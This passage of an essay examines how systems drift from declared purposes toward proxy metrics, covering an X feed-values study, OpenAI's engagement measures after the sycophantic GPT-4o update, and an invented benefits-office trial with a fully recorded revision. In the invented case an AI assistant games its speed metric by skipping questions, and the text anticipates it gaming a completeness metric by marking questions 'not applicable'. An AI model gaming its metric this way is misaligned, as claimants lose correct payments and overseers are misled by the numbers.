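For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and independence, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats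 (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, but replies matched them much less, presumably because people reply to things that annoy them. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Facebook gave a significant comment 30 times the weight of a like. The researchers have not tested whether replies cause the mismatch. If they do, a platform could keep using engagement data and reduce the weight on replies, which would be a much smaller change than replacing the metric.

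### ChatGPT after April 2025

OpenAI first responded to the sycophantic GPT-4o update by repairing the system and promising better tests. In August it also described the product's purpose in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they return because ChatGPT is useful.

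As a declared purpose, this is better than most. It lists the rejected measures and states the assumption that links return visits to usefulness. But it doesn't specify what finding would refute that assumption, which is doubtful for the people OpenAI was worried about. A man who depends on a chatbot for reassurance will return more reliably than one who gets his tax question answered. He also has more effect on the metric, because someone who visits every day adds seven times as much to the average number of daily users as someone who visits once a week.

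The statement came with product changes. ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT would soon help people think through high-stakes personal decisions instead of giving them an answer. Break reminders plainly discourage time spent, but they could either raise or lower return visits.

Later that week OpenAI released GPT-5 and immediately cut off access to GPT-4o. As Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports, this caused the largest user backlash in the company's history, and within about a week paying users had the old model back. Altman said the company had assumed that nearly everyone would be happy with an upgrade and had not considered the relationships some people had formed with the old model, so the withdrawal was not a deliberate choice to put users' well-being ahead of their attachment.

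The return of GPT-4o is just as hard to interpret. The people who lost by the change had objected, and OpenAI listened, as the third test requires. Restoring the model also kept customers who might have canceled. An organization could have made the same choice whether it put users' interests first or cared only about keeping them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

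According to the New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. The investigation also reported an accompanying memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily active users by the end of the year. The August statement had rejected time spent as a measure but kept return visits as something to "pay attention to". A growth target with a deadline puts optimization pressure on return visits, and the statement did not rule this out because it rejected one proxy while keeping a closely related one.

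In early 2026, OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reported that daily and weekly active users were still reaching record highs. It also made the case for advertising in ChatGPT, provided that the ads are clearly labeled and useful. Advertising gives a company another reason to want frequent visits, because an advertiser would pay much more to reach someone who uses ChatGPT every night than someone who needs it only twice a month. The company had earlier argued that satisfied people would subscribe for the long term, and both of these people would pay the same for a subscription.

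The declared change altered some features, and OpenAI says that it has changed how it uses feedback. But there is no clear public case in which the company accepted fewer return visits because other evidence showed that users were better off, and the October target suggests the opposite priority. Outsiders see few of the relevant decisions, so such cases may exist. OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt by publishing one, or by reporting whether the people who return most often are doing better or worse than a year earlier.

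### A revision from start to finish

In an invented case, a benefits office uses an AI assistant to interview claimants and prepare their claims, which caseworkers then approve. The assistant's declared purpose is "to help everyone who claims get the correct payment, on time". The proxy metric is the share of interviews that the assistant finishes within 15 minutes.

In 2026 that share rises from 60 to 85 percent. Over the same year, caseworkers who recheck random claims find that correct payments have fallen from 88 to 81 percent, which fires a review trigger. The office goes through the diagnosis:

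- The outcome evidence is sound. Two caseworkers independently rechecked 200 of the same claims and agreed on 190, and the benefit rules had not changed.
- The system is meeting its metric.
- The metric is failing the purpose. Quick interviews used to go with correct payments because simple claims are both quick and easy. After a year of training, the assistant is quick because it skips questions about rent and child care.
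- The purpose is still right. The claimants' representatives want faster payments, but not wrong ones.

The office therefore keeps the purpose and proposes a new metric, completeness, which is the share of claims in which the assistant has obtained every fact the payment depends on. The developer trains a new version on this metric.

Before anyone sees results, the office sets a rule for adopting the new version. The share of correct payments must rise by at least 3 percentage points overall, and it may not fall by more than 1 point for any group on a published list. The two versions then run side by side for eight weeks. Software randomly assigns 4,000 new claims to one version or the other, and caseworkers recheck every claim without knowing which version prepared it.

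| Correct payments | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 1,620 of 2,000 (81%) | 1,720 of 2,000 (86%) | +5 points |
| Non-native speakers | 296 of 400 (74%) | 284 of 400 (71%) | −3 points |
| Everyone else | 1,324 of 1,600 (82.75%) | 1,436 of 1,600 (89.75%) | +7 points |

The overall gain passes the rule and the loss among non-native speakers fails it, so the office cannot adopt the new version.

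The developer objects that the 3-point loss among non-native speakers may be due to chance. This is plausible, since with 400 claims per version, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 3. But if non-native speakers had shared the 5-point gain, the trial would have measured a loss of 3 points or more only about 0.4 percent of the time. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the new version leaves them out of the improvement, though only weak evidence that it harms them.

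A harder objection is that the new version does more good than harm. Per 2,000 claims, 112 more people in the majority are paid correctly, and 12 fewer non-native speakers are. Someone who only counted correct payments would adopt it. The office wrote its rule to prevent that kind of trade, because non-native speakers already got worse service and a family can lose its home over a wrong payment. People can reasonably disagree with that choice, but they should have raised it before the trial, when nobody knew which group would lose.

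A manager then suggests giving the new version only to native speakers. The majority would get the gain without the loss to the minority. But one group would have a worse service than the other, the office would be under less pressure to improve it, and the arrangement may be unlawful. Since the rule doesn't provide for it, the manager has to submit it as a new proposal with its own review.

Meanwhile, caseworkers read the 116 incorrect claims from non-native speakers who had the new version. In 70 of them, the claimant had misunderstood a long question about who was liable for the rent. The assistant had recorded an answer, so the claim counted as complete. The fault lies partly in the assistant's wording and partly in the metric, which doesn't register whether the claimant understood. The office enters all this in its record:

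| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | "To help everyone who claims get the correct payment, on time" (unchanged) |
| Old metric | Interviews finished within 15 minutes; dropped because correct payments fell from 88% to 81% as it rose |
| Proposed metric | Completeness of claims |
| Rule for adoption | At least +3 points overall, no listed group below −1; fixed on December 14, 2026 |
| Trial | January 11 to March 7, 2027; 4,000 claims |
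| Result | +5 points overall; −3 points for non-native speakers |
| Decision | Not adopted, March 22, 2027, by the office's review panel, on which claimants hold three of nine seats |
| Objections | The developer's argument about luck and the manager's proposal for separate versions, both attached in full |
| Until the next trial | The old version stays, without the speed target and with compulsory questions on rent and child care |
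| Next trial | Shorter questions, a choice of languages, and a step in which claimants confirm the facts; same rule, twice as many non-native speakers |

Even with the new version blocked, the old one still needs revising because its metric had already displaced the goal. Dropping the speed target removes the pressure to be fast, and the compulsory questions repair the worst of the damage.

The office also owes a remedy to the people it paid wrongly. The rechecks found 380 incorrect payments under the old version and 280 under the new one, and the office corrects all 660. It pays arrears with interest to those who got too little, and does not reclaim money from those who got too much after answering honestly. Among non-native speakers, the new version produced 12 more errors than the old. Nobody can tell which 12 of the 116 people would have been paid correctly under the old version, so all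 of them get the same treatment. The office also phones claimants who gave up during the interview, because they don't appear in the payment figures.

Many more people lost money before the trial. If the assistant prepared 12,000 claims in 2026 and between 12 and 19 percent were wrong, the office made between 1,440 and 2,280 incorrect payments that year. The office starts with the claims in which the assistant skipped a question and contacts those claimants itself, because waiting for appeals would mostly help people who already suspect a mistake. The American transplant network took the same approach when it restored the waiting time that patients had lost because of a faulty formula.

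The panel has set an expiry date for the completeness metric, although the office has not yet adopted it. The metric may be used in the second trial and, if the new version passes, until March 31, 2028. After that, the developer may not train on it and managers may not use it to set targets unless the panel renews it based on new rechecks. The assistant could learn to complete claims by marking difficult questions "not applicable", much as it learned to save time by skipping them, so caseworkers will check for this in each month's sample.
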